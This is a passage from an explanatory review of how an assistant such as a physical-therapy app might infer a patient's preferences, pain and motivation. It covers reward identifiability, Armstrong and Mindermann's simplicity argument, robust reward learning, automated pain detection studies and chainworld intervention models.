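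3. Subtracting the discounted value of what comes next from the value of each action leaves its reward.

Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because the model can still fit any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions. Both are right, but the second point matters more to an assistant. Suppose the app assumes that skipping is worth 0 and a recovered day is worth 1, when a recovered day is actually worth 2 to the patient in pain. The app would estimate the burden of a session as 1 instead of 5.5. Its estimates would fit the patient's record perfectly, but it would predict that an easier session would raise attendance to 56%, when the true figure is 70%.

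Some situations do offer a believable anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading fiction in instalments, in which the researchers set the reward for giving up the story to zero. That seems reasonable for a story but less so for the app, because a patient who gives it up still has a bad shoulder.

### Rational, indifferent or perverse

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the patient plans. But people can plan badly, forget things and hold false beliefs, so an assistant has to infer both what a person wants and how they turn those wants into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an assistant that must learn both from behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's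 skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour if p(R) is the policy they follow.

If there are no restrictions on the planner, every reward function fits every policy, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always return the policy that the observer saw. So unless the assistant assumes something about how the patient plans, nothing the patient does can count as evidence against any theory of what the patient wants.

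Results of this kind are common in learning theory, and the standard escape is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and show that three absurd pairs come out among the simplest:

- **The indifferent patient.** Every reward is 0, and the planner always returns the observed policy. The patient wants nothing and acts out of pure habit.
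- **The perfectly rational patient.** The reward is 1 for whatever the patient does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward. A patient who skips on Tuesday wanted exactly that.
- **The perfectly anti-rational patient.** The reward is −1 for whatever the patient does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the lowest immediate reward. The patient hates every one of their own choices and makes them without fail.

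These pairs are simple because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. The absurd pairs are therefore within a small constant of the minimum complexity.

A sensible description of a real patient is probably longer, because it has to say which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, in experiments, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planning would have to say how strong that effect is for chocolate and for wine. It would also have to decide what counts as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people disagree about this between cultures, within cultures and even with themselves.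 This half of their argument is a conjecture, which they support with reasons but do not prove.

One could try to resist Armstrong and Mindermann's argument by treating biases as the result of a brain making the best use of limited time and memory. A short description of those limits might then generate a long list of biases. They reply that this approach is extremely hard to carry out in practice, and that it wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

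A preference for simple explanations can't separate a patient who wants to get better from one who wants to stay injured but keeps failing to. Each explanation pairs a reward function, which describes what the patient wants, with a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Reversing both halves of the correct pair gives a patient who wants the opposite of recovery and a planner that systematically works against whatever goal it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair fits the behaviour exactly as well, and it is about as simple because it adds only two minus signs. An assistant that has no idea which reward function is right also can't avoid the risk by choosing a cautious policy. For every policy, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function.

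The theorem assumes the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. This assumption is needed because a language could be designed to express the right answer in one character, which would make that answer the simplest. Even if simplicity takes account of a program's running time as well as its length, it still doesn't identify the right answer.

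The theorem depends mainly on allowing any planner, however strange, which no practical system does. The inverse planning models in the previous section all assumed that people roughly pursue what they want, and some did well at recovering people's actual goals. The theorem is consistent with that success, but it shows that the success depended on an assumption the researchers supplied and could not have learned from behaviour.

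### What an assistant could assume

People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about human nature that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that would be enough.

Most designers would readily assume that people seldom work steadily against their own interests. This assumption rules out the perfectly anti-rational patient, but it can't distinguish a comfortable patient from one in pain, because both pursue what they want sensibly. Assumptions about human nature can therefore exclude absurd explanations of behaviour and still leave the ones that worry a physiotherapist.

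Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure like a computer program could tell which motive she had, provided that the labels in the program meant what they appeared to mean.

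An app can't read a patient that way, but it can look for a wince or ask a question. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, the wince and the answer are also behaviour, and an anti-rational patient would type "it hurts" when nothing hurt. Taking a report of pain as evidence of pain is therefore another assumption, but it is a very reasonable one, and it separates the two patients in the table.

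Sometimes the observer knows the reward from the start. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that takes the reward to be 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the players' choices of where to serve reveal what they believe about their chances. This reverses the usual problem of inferring the reward from choices, and it works because hardly anyone doubts that professionals want to win. The app cannot safely make a similar assumption about what a patient wants on a Tuesday evening.

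Machine-learning researchers have tried restricting the form of the reward instead. One method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, tries to learn the reward and the state-dependent term separately. Rawat and Rust recount a test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained by an older imitation method failed completely, but with the reward learned by the newer method, the robot could learn a new way to crawl. Kang shows that the separation is guaranteed only under strict conditions. One is that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. This would be a bad assumption for physical therapy, because the effort and pain of a session come from doing the exercises.

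Watching the same person in different environments is more useful. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough. The last row of the table gives a small example, in which the patient in pain starts to attend more often than the comfortable patient when the exercise becomes more effective. The review also cites Yao and colleagues (2024), who show that watching experts who plan over different lengths of time can determine both rewards and discount factors. Moving the goal closer in the opening calculation relied on a similar idea.

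Changing the exercise helps the app only if the patient knows that the new one works better, since people plan with the probabilities they believe in. The rewards must also stay the same from one situation to the next, but pain can change overnight. If attendance rises in the week when the exercise changes, the reason may be that the shoulder has stopped hurting. Different environments also can't rule out the absurd planners, which fit the person's behaviour in all of them. An assistant needs an assumption about planning before variety can help with the rest.

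### Choosing the next situation

If situations differ in what they reveal, the assistant could choose them deliberately, but it needs to be careful about which feature it varies. For example, an app that varied only the distance to the goal could not distinguish the impatient patient from the opening, who has a discount factor of 0.5 and values the goal at 10, from someone with a discount factor of 0.9 who values it at 2.5. With an effort cost of 2, both exercise when the goal is one or two steps away and skip when it is further off.

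An assistant can tell the two patients apart by changing the effort as well. If the goal is one step away and the effort is 3, the impatient patient exercises and the other skips. If the goal is three steps away and the effort is 1.5, the impatient patient skips and the other exercises. Either test would work, but the second puts less strain on a shoulder that may be injured.

For realistic tasks, there are far too many possible tests to check by hand, and Nofshin describes finding a good one as a difficult search problem. In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm that uses information theory to generate informative environments. They report, from both theory and experiments, that it does so efficiently and improves reward learning.

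In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), the learner repeatedly picks an environment, watches the person act in it and updates its estimate of the reward function. In the 2022 preprint of the same title, the learner chooses the next environment by calculating how well different policies would do in each candidate environment under each reward function it is considering. It then picks the environment with the highest Bayesian regret, where not knowing the reward function is expected to reduce performance most.

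In experiments, this approach needed fewer demonstrations and worked better when the environment changed. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that methods that learn from a single environment can fail when its dynamics change slightly, even with plenty of data.

An app has to learn what moves a person from few interactions. Nofshin puts the number in tasks like physical therapy at tens to hundreds per person, compared with thousands for learning algorithms in robotics. The app is also limited in what it can test. The designer of a simulated maze can move the walls at will, but a physiotherapist can't make an ankle heal faster to find out what the patient wants. An app can vary things such as the length of a session or the date of a milestone, but these changes may not distinguish between the possible explanations for the patient's behaviour.

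### Acting on every explanation that still fits

The assistant still has to act when it has no more tests to run. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) says that most existing methods more or less arbitrarily pick one of the reward functions that fit the person's behaviour and act as if it were true, without estimating how badly this could turn out.

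Lazzati and Metelli propose keeping the whole set of reward functions that fit, which they call the feasible set. Each piece of evidence, such as a demonstration or a stated preference, removes the reward functions that conflict with it. The designer then defines a loss for the task at hand, meaning how much worse a given decision would be than the best one if a particular reward function were true. The assistant chooses the decision x whose worst loss over the feasible set F is smallest:

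x* = argminₓ max_{r ∈ F} L(r, x)

The assistant can also use the size of that worst loss to judge whether its evidence is good enough for the task. If the loss is small, the assistant can go ahead despite the remaining ambiguity. If it is large, the assistant should collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. The same evidence can be good enough for one decision and useless for another, as with the badge and the easier session.

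The Rob-ReL algorithm uses this idea to estimate how strongly a person prefers one way of behaving to another. It finds the lowest and highest strengths of preference that fit the evidence and returns the midpoint, so it can't be wrong by more than half the range. In a small simulation, a person assigns different values to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road, and Rob-ReL estimates how much this person prefers always steering right to always steering left. After six pieces of evidence, the possible values ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. A method that picked any reward function that fit the evidence could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

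The estimate was fairly close, but its range included zero, so the evidence did not establish which option the person preferred. An assistant that reported only the 0.2 would hide that uncertainty. The example has only three unknown values, and the guarantee also depends on the true reward function being in the set.

Guarding against the worst case can also make an assistant very cautious. In the earlier example of the app, encouraging the patient is worth 4 if they are unmotivated and −4 if they are in pain, while easing the programme is worth 0 and 2 respectively. Encouragement is therefore 6 worse than the best choice if the patient is in pain, and easing is 4 worse if they are unmotivated. An app that follows the worst-case rule eases the programme for as long as pain remains possible, even at a probability of 5%, when encouragement has an expected value of 3.6 and easing has 0.1.

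Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because their setting provides no probabilities for the reward functions. An app that assigns them probabilities would encourage this patient. But behaviour that two explanations predict equally well can't change their relative odds, as with the first skipped session. If the 5% came from the designers' guess about patients in general, a year of watching this patient exercise and skip sessions would leave it at 5%, whether or not the shoulder hurt.

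## How far can pain be measured from outside?

A wince or a typed answer could distinguish two patients who otherwise behave identically, if winces and answers are good evidence of pain. How good they are depends partly on what pain is. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind that goes with injury to the body's tissues or the threat of it, whether or not either is present. In its notes to the definition, IASP distinguishes pain from nociception, the nervous system's response to a harmful stimulus, and cautions against inferring pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. Speech is only one of several ways to express pain, and someone who can't communicate may still be in pain.

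The association adopted this wording in 2020. The 1979 version referred to experiences "described in terms of such damage", which critics said left out infants and people with dementia. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) reports that the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues advised the task force that the old wording confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is in pain. A POMDP separates the two by treating the pain as the hidden state and the person's answer, wince or pulse reading as an observation that may mislead.

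Pain also differs from injury. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* explains that pain can outlast the healing of the tissue. Conditions such as chronic low back pain can also occur without damage that a doctor can demonstrate. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the definition ties pain to tissue damage and then allows for pain where an observer finds no damage. This matters for the therapy app, whose payoffs assumed that pushing a patient in pain may aggravate the injury. That could be true two weeks after the accident and false a year later, so even if the app could measure pain perfectly, the physiotherapist would still have to judge whether pushing might aggravate the injury.

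### Asking the patient

Because pain is an experience, the person having it is usually the best witness, and clinicians treat self-report as the standard. Patients give a number from 0 to 10 or mark a point on a line, and children can choose from a row of faces. A 2019 draft of the IASP notes said that a person's report of pain should be "accepted as such and respected". The final version says only that it should be respected. That seems right for an assistant too, because a report is strong evidence but can be wrong.

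*Facial Expression-based Pain Detection* (Tarkhan, Bijani et al., 2026) lists memory, culture, psychology and context among the things that distort patients' reports of pain, and adds that patients may have motives for reporting too much or too little. This makes reports harder for the app to interpret, because it is trying to infer motivation as well as pain. A patient may understate pain to keep a streak going, or exaggerate it to stay on the sofa. Suppose patients in pain type "it hurts" nine times in ten, and unmotivated patients use it as an excuse three times in ten. Reading "it hurts" then raises the app's belief that the patient is in pain from 0.5 to 0.75, the same increase as from the hypothetical wince.

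Reports are also intermittent, and hospitals can record them late. In one intensive-care dataset, staff completed 26% of pain assessments more than an hour after the time written on the chart.

### Reading the face

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed the Facial Action Coding System in 1978. It breaks expressions into small movements called action units, such as lowering the brow, and a trained coder or a program scores the intensity of each. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* (Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang, 2026) describes a pain score that adds up four elements: brow lowering, tightening around the eyes, nose wrinkling or upper-lip raising, and eye closing.

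These movements also have causes other than pain. Cheek raising, which counts towards the tightening around the eyes, is also part of a smile, and nose wrinkling is part of disgust. People can suppress or fake an expression. Parkinson's disease reduces facial expression, and dementia can reduce or increase it. The software also does worse when the head is turned or something covers part of the face.

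Tarkhan and colleagues tested a camera system on 50 patients recovering from surgery, treating each patient's own pain rating as correct. The system's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.74. It recognised 85% of the cases in which patients reported no pain, but only 44% of those in which they reported severe pain. The researchers did not run a final test on a separate group of new patients. They also excluded three patients who needed opioids during the observation period. These patients were probably among those in the most pain.

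The system sets a baseline from the patient's resting face in the first few seconds, so if the patient is already hurting, the baseline may include some of that pain. It also multiplies the score from facial movements by 1.3 for an angry face and 0.7 for a happy one, so an irritated patient gets a higher pain score than a cheerful one with the same movements. This is a problem for the therapy app, since a patient who doesn't want to exercise may well look irritated.

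### Sweat, pulse and brain activity

Skin conductance rises when sweat glands become active, which happens in many kinds of stress and excitement. An optical pulse sensor, like the one in a smartwatch, records changes in the volume of blood under the skin, which depend on breathing and body temperature as well as arousal. Exercise makes people sweat, breathe harder and warm up whether or not it hurts, so both signals are hardest to interpret during exercise, when they would be most useful to the app.

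The AI4Pain Grand Challenge, a yearly competition, tests how well programs recognise pain from such signals in people who were not in their training data. Its *Data and Protocol* for 2025 describes 65 participants, 12 of whom the organisers kept back for the final test. Teams had to sort recordings into no pain, low pain and high pain, and were scored against the level the experimenters had set. The organisers' *baseline results* on the test group were 38.5% correct from skin conductance, 45.7% from the pulse and 52.3% from four signals combined, compared with 33% for guessing. The winning team, from the University of Zaragoza, reached 70.1%, according to the *challenge results*.

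In 2026 the task was to distinguish between no pain, pain in the hand and pain in the arm. Experimenters caused the pain with electrical stimulation, and the correct answer was where they had applied it. The program that Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling* was right 49.1% of the time on 12 new people. It was much better at detecting pain than at locating it. On the 12 people used to choose the model, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.82 for detecting pain and 0.55 for telling arm from hand. The researchers explain that the nerves behind sweating and pulse changes are not organised by body region in a way wearable sensors can pick up. A wristband that detected pain would therefore be little help in deciding whether it came from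 the shoulder.

Brain signals reflect pain along with everything else the brain is doing. Viderman, Kalikanov and colleagues (2026), in *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*, review 47 studies and describe the findings on the brain's electrical activity in chronic pain as inconsistent. Some researchers saw stronger theta and gamma rhythms in patients, and others saw weaker alpha and beta rhythms. *The AI4Pain Grand Challenge 2024* reports a baseline accuracy of 43.3% on new people using near-infrared light measurements of the brain, again with three levels of pain.

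Bodies differ so much that a pain detector might work better if it were adapted to each person. *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment* (Hihn, Eisawy and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on recordings of skin conductance and heart activity from healthy volunteers. In the largest of the three datasets, 87 people felt four levels of heat for four seconds at a time, and the researchers treated the heat level as the true pain level. The program averages a few labelled recordings of each level into a typical pattern, or prototype, and assigns a new recording to the level whose prototype it most resembles.

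The program distinguished the strongest heat from no heat 85.8% of the time when the volunteer was new to it and the prototypes came from other people. Using prototypes from the volunteer's own recordings raised this to 86.3%. Personalisation helped more when the program chose among all five levels, raising accuracy from 35.5% to 40.1%. However, the gains came mostly in the middle levels, and the program became worse at recognising the absence of pain. A therapy app would also struggle to collect the labelled examples needed for personalisation. It can't apply heat to the patient's arm, so it would have to ask how much the shoulder hurts, which the detector was meant to estimate.

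The largest test used ordinary hospital monitors. In *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Liu and Zhang (2026) matched 52,082 pain reports from 21,514 intensive-care and emergency patients with the minute of pulse signal before each report. They tested whether the system could predict from that signal if a patient had reported any pain, using 2,905 patients who were new to the system. They also trained models on intensive-care patients and tested them on emergency patients, and the reverse.

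An app needs to detect whether a patient hurts more now than before, so the most relevant test compares two moments in the same person. When emergency patients reported pain at one moment and no pain at another within four hours, the model trained in intensive care gave the painful moment the higher score 72% of the time. When the researchers removed the patient's earlier pulse recording but kept its timing, the figure fell to 53%, close to chance. Comparing patients with their own recent past therefore seems to help a good deal, though only 145 emergency patients had such a pair of reports.

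### Watching the patient

When patients can't rate their own pain, staff often use an observer scale. The Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale (PAINAD) gives up to two points each for breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console. A total of two or more counts as pain. Fear or breathlessness can also raise several of these scores.

PainChek, a commercial app, scans the face for three seconds, looking for nine signs of pain. A staff member then ticks any of 33 other signs they observe, so artificial intelligence supplies at most nine of the 42 points. In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) tested the app on 63 people with dementia who were new to it, in two London-area hospitals. They used the patients' scores on PAINAD and another observer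 scale as the reference standard for pain.

PainChek's scores correlated with PAINAD's at 0.53 when patients were resting and at 0.79 just after they had moved, for example from bed to chair. The therapy app's movement check has the same advantage, because a sore shoulder is easier to notice when it moves. But scores can correlate even when tools use different cutoffs for pain, and these two tools' results differed widely. At rest, PainChek indicated pain in 14% of assessments, while PAINAD indicated it in 40% of patients.

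Sampson and colleagues conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable. Their design may make it look slightly better than it is, because one of the two raters filled in PainChek and both comparison scales for the same patient. PainChek's scores also correlated about as strongly with a general scale of physical discomfort (0.56, ignoring the sign) as with PAINAD at rest. That is reassuring for finding patients who need attention, but less so for choosing between a painkiller and help with breathing.

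### What counts as the right answer

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with a report, an observer's score, an electrode's position or a level of heat, not with pain itself. Researchers call what a detector is compared with the criterion, and a flawed criterion can make the worse of two detectors look better. Suppose that 50 of 100 exercise sessions are painful, and that patients report pain in 40 of those and in 5 of the others. If the reports are the criterion, a detector that reproduced them would score 100%, although it missed 10 painful sessions. A detector that sensed pain perfectly would score 85%, because it would disagree with the 15 reports that were wrong.

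Training has the same problem, since a program trained on stoical patients' reports learns to miss their pain. If it is trained on staff ratings instead, it learns the staff's mistakes, and Tarkhan and colleagues cite evidence that professionals may systematically underestimate pain.

A small study suggests that the choice of rater could change which signals seem useful. *Event-Aligned Analysis of Multi-Rater Pain Assessments Using Continuous Wearable Physiology* (Farahani, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 patients who wore wristbands during procedures for spinal pain, while patients, nurses and clinicians each rated the pain. The researchers treated none of these ratings as the truth and did not test a detector. Patients and clinicians disagreed most. Heart rate tended to fall before patients reported more pain and to rise before clinicians reported more pain. Skin conductance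 rose more clearly before the clinicians' reports than before the patients'.

This could be chance, since there were only 41 to 47 events for each group of raters, or it could be an effect of movement, anticipation or the timing of medication. If the pattern is real, skin conductance would look like a better pain sensor in a study that relied on clinicians' ratings than in one that relied on patients' ratings.

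Experiments that apply heat in a laboratory can label pain by temperature instead of relying on human raters, but temperature measures the stimulus rather than the experience. The same temperature can hurt one volunteer and hardly bother another, so a detector that correctly registered no pain in the second volunteer would be marked wrong. It is also doubtful whether four seconds of heat resembles months of shoulder pain. The heat starts suddenly after a calm period that provides a comparison, while long-lasting pain may have no sudden start or calm period. According to the X-ITE Pain challenge's *Data & Protocol*, studies have recognised intense pain with up to 90% accuracy, but low and medium levels remain hard to tell apart.

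Viderman and colleagues add that psychological and social influences shape chronic pain, and that researchers have almost entirely left them out of AI systems. Many of the studies they review report accuracies above 85%, but many also use small samples, and few test their systems in real-world care.

### Turning error rates into beliefs

A POMDP can use even a poor detector, as long as the designer knows how poor it is. Two numbers are enough for a detector that either signals pain or stays silent. Sensitivity is the probability of a signal when the patient is in pain, and specificity is the probability of silence when the patient isn't. They fill in the observation function O:

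- O(pain, signal) = sensitivity, and O(pain, silence) = 1 − sensitivity;
- O(no pain, signal) = 1 − specificity, and O(no pain, silence) = specificity.

Ding and colleagues trained a pulse model in intensive care and tested it on emergency patients, where its sensitivity was 0.713 and its specificity 0.641. If the app treats low motivation as its "no pain" state and starts from a belief of 0.5, a signal raises the probability of pain to about 0.67 and no signal lowers it to about 0.31. The table compares this model with the invented wince and with other detectors. The rates for Kyprakis and colleagues were calculated from their results on the people used to choose the model, so they are probably optimistic. Those for Hihn and colleagues assume that errors are equally common in both directions.

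| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Belief after a signal | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app's wince (invented) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Pulse, emergency patients (Ding and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Four wearable signals, electrical pain (Kyprakis and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Strongest heat or none (Hihn and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
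| Weakest heat or none (Hihn and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The app encourages the patient when its estimated probability of pain is below 0.4, so a negative result from any one of these detectors would be enough to switch it from easing the programme to encouraging the patient. With the pulse model, this would happen in 29% of the sessions in which the patient was in pain.

When the pulse model signalled pain in emergency patients, the patient had reported pain 78% of the time. Designers should not use that figure in the app, because it depends on how common pain is in an emergency department. If pain is the reason for only one skipped session in five, the same signal raises the app's estimated probability of pain from 0.2 to just 0.33, and encouragement is still the better choice.

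Repeated readings can also make the belief too strong. The POMDP assumes that each observation depends only on the current hidden state and the last action, so ten signals in a row would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.999. But if the patient's cold hands distort the pulse reading, all ten signals could come from the same error. The model should then include the cold hands as another hidden state, or count closely spaced readings as one.

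Published rates may not apply to the app. Ding and colleagues measured specificity in hospital patients who reported no pain. The app's designers would have to measure how often their detector signals pain in someone who is bored, annoyed and halfway through a set of arm raises. They would do this by comparing its output with patients' reports. The resulting rates would describe how well the detector predicts what patients say, so the app should also allow for errors in those reports.

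### Patients who cannot speak

The case for automated pain detection is much stronger for people on a ventilator or with advanced dementia, because the alternative is a nurse's judgement or nothing. For patients who can answer, a detector has to improve on simply asking them. Kyprakis and colleagues cite an estimate that over half of ventilated patients have unrelieved moderate to severe pain. Sampson and colleagues cite a figure of up to 57% for pain among people with dementia who have unplanned hospital admissions, and note that poorly managed pain can lead such patients to refuse care or become aggressive. Staff who don't recognise the pain may mistake this for difficult behaviour, much as the app may mistake a skip caused by pain for low motivation.

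Hospital staff often don't know how a particular patient shows pain. A structured check may help by listing signs a stranger can look for. When Sampson and colleagues removed the PainChek items that require a week's acquaintance with the patient, the correlation between two raters' scores at rest rose from 0.71 to 0.78. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang cite studies in which the faces of people with cognitive impairments showed pain at least as clearly as those of healthy people.

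However, as Viderman and colleagues point out, researchers lack the usual criterion, self-report, for patients who can't report their pain. A detector trained on people who can speak may work for these patients, but no one can check it in the same way. It is probably safest to let a signal prompt a nurse to look more closely, and never to treat the absence of a signal as a reason to withhold pain relief. The gap between PainChek's 14% and PAINAD's 40% suggests how many patients might otherwise go without relief.

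The European Union's AI Act treats pain differently from emotion. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition.

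## How does an assistant learn a model of someone who keeps changing?

A patient who uses the therapy app once a day for three months gives it about ninety observations. Meanwhile the shoulder heals, the streak loses its novelty and the prompts may become annoying, so the early observations describe a somewhat different person from the late ones. If the patient deletes the app in week three, the app will have collected only about twenty observations. Both figures fall within the tens to hundreds of interactions per person that Nofshin expects for such tasks.

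A flexible learner, which records separately what happens in every situation, needs far more data than this. Nofshin and colleagues ran some of their tests on a grid of 40 squares. An assistant that plans directly on that grid has to distinguish 160 combinations of the person's position and last move. With three possible actions for each combination, it has 480 cases to learn about, and in ninety days it could try fewer than a fifth of them. Their alternative describes the person with eleven numbers, so the assistant can apply one observation to many situations. For example, a patient who skips a session three steps from the goal would probably skip it four steps away too. This makes the app less flexible, and if the patient doesn't fit the description, more data will not correct the error.

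### A patient on a chain

Nofshin and colleagues call their method behaviour model reinforcement learning. It builds on Shin and colleagues' idea that an app can treat its user as an MDP and intervene on the parameters. The patient plans perfectly, but with parameters, such as a very low discount factor, that lead away from the patient's own goal. The assistant has its own MDP, whose state is the patient's progress and last action.

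Each day the assistant can raise the patient's discount factor, reduce the burden of exercising, or do nothing. It might raise the discount factor by guiding the patient through "episodic future thinking", which means imagining a future event as if it were happening now. (Whether an app should change how someone weighs the future is a separate ethical question.) It might reduce the burden by offering a badge.

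The simplest version of the patient is a chainworld, in which all progress lies along a single line. Its eleven numbers are:

- four rewards: the burden of a session, the cost of losing progress, the value of reaching the goal and the value of quitting;
- four probabilities: that a session brings progress, that skipping loses progress, that skipping leads to quitting, and a separate chance of quitting at the very start of the chain;
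- the patient's discount factor;
- the effects of the assistant's two interventions, one on the discount factor and one on the burden.

If exercising is worthwhile at one point on the chain, it is worthwhile at every point nearer the goal. The patient therefore only has to compare two plans, always exercising and always skipping. With k steps to go, the value of always exercising is

V = g qᵏ − c (1 − qᵏ) / (1 − γ), where q = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

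Here g is the value of the goal, c is the burden of each session, γ is the discount factor and p is the probability that a session brings progress. The first term is the discounted value of recovery, and the second is the total discounted burden of the sessions before it. The discount q applies to each step of progress instead of each day, which accounts for sessions that achieve nothing.

If a patient makes progress in every session, q equals γ. In this example, reaching the goal is worth 10, each session is worth −1 and quitting is worth 0. With three steps to go and a discount factor of 0.5, recovery is worth 1.25 today and the three sessions subtract 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so pursuing the goal is worth −0.5 and the patient gives up. At a discount factor of 0.6, recovery is worth 2.16 and the sessions subtract 1.96, so pursuing the goal is worth 0.2 and the patient exercises. The table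 gives the value of pursuit at each distance from the goal, with and without help.

| Steps to go | No help | Discount factor raised to 0.6 | Burden cut to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.25 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.40 |

These small changes work only because progress is certain. If each session had a 50% chance of achieving nothing, pursuing the goal from three steps away would be worth about −1.5, even at a discount factor of 0.6.

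The last column also depends on the odd assumption that the patient in the model plans as if the lower burden would last all the way to the goal, even though each intervention lasts only one day. A patient who knew that only today's session came with a badge would count the later sessions at their full burden, get −0.1 and skip.

### When to step in

The table follows the pattern that Nofshin and colleagues prove for every chainworld. The assistant does nothing when the patient is far from the goal, because neither intervention would get them to exercise, or when the patient is near it, because they would exercise anyway. In between, an intervention can change the patient's choice. The assistant intervenes there if the value of reaching the goal outweighs the total penalty for all the interventions still needed. If both interventions would work, it picks the one with the smaller penalty.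 When the penalties are large, it waits until the patient is closer to the goal.

The width of the window depends partly on the burden of each session. One of their examples has a very short-sighted patient, with a discount factor of 0.1. If the burden is 2 per session, the best policy intervenes only on the last step before the goal. If the burden is 0.3, it intervenes at the first four positions but not at the fifth.

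The assistant does nothing for the patient who is furthest from recovery because it has only two interventions, and neither is strong enough. This seems harsh, and a physiotherapist would look for a third intervention, such as setting a nearer milestone.

An assistant can also use the three windows to decide how much detail its model of a person needs. Nofshin and colleagues call two models of a person equivalent if they lead to the same best policy for the assistant, even if the people they describe behave differently. They prove that any model whose best policy has three windows is equivalent to some chainworld, so the assistant can plan with that chainworld and still find the best policy.

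Several realistic complications are harmless in this sense. Patients may become less likely to quit as they near the goal, which fits the goal-gradient hypothesis that motivation grows with proximity. Progress may combine several measures, such as joint strength and the ability to do daily tasks, as long as they reduce to a single distance. Prompts may also backfire. The equivalent chainworld is then one where prompts have no effect, so the assistant leaves the patient alone.

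The case with several reasons for quitting is less reassuring. Low motivation and pain can each have their own chain ending in dropout, and if any of these chains can end the treatment abruptly, the chainworld replaces them all with a single probability of quitting. This loses nothing if the assistant can only offer badges and exercises in imagination. But an assistant that could also make the programme easier would need different policies for a patient in pain and a bored one, so the two patients would no longer be equivalent.

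The proof for this case also assumes that exercising moves a patient no closer to dropping out. This assumption fits boredom better than an inflamed joint, which exercise may make worse. Another version lets exercise build up fatigue that a rest day removes, but only if the effect of every session and rest day is certain.

### How quickly the chainworld learns

The assistant fits the chainworld to a person by drawing many random sets of parameter values and keeping the set that makes the person's record most likely. As with the patients described earlier, the assistant may not be able to tell from the record whether the person is impatient or places little value on the goal, but it only has to get the windows right.

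Nofshin and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated people, with 15 episodes each. When the people were chainworlds, the method matched the best possible policy in fewer episodes than any other method tested. A model-free learner, which estimates the value of each prompt without modelling the person, needed at least 100 episodes to do better than random prompting. On large grids, a learner that estimated the full transition table still did no better than random prompting after 15 episodes.

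An episode runs until the person recovers or quits, so even the fast learner needs several complete attempts by the same person. That may be realistic for someone who starts a language course every January, but a patient with one injured shoulder may quit once and never reinstall the app. The reported results also leave out simulated people who could not have reached the goal even under the best policy, for example because their burden was too high for any prompt to overcome.

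The next table shows the assistant's average reward in the sixth episode when people did not fit the chainworld. "Rival" means the best of the five alternatives. The assistant gained 1 point for a recovery and lost 50 for a dropout, 1 for each intervention and 0.5 for each step without an intervention. A ten-point gap is therefore equivalent to about one extra dropout in every five episodes.

| Departure from the chainworld | Small: chainworld | Small: rival | Large: chainworld | Large: rival |
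|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal fluctuates | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Discount factor fluctuates | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
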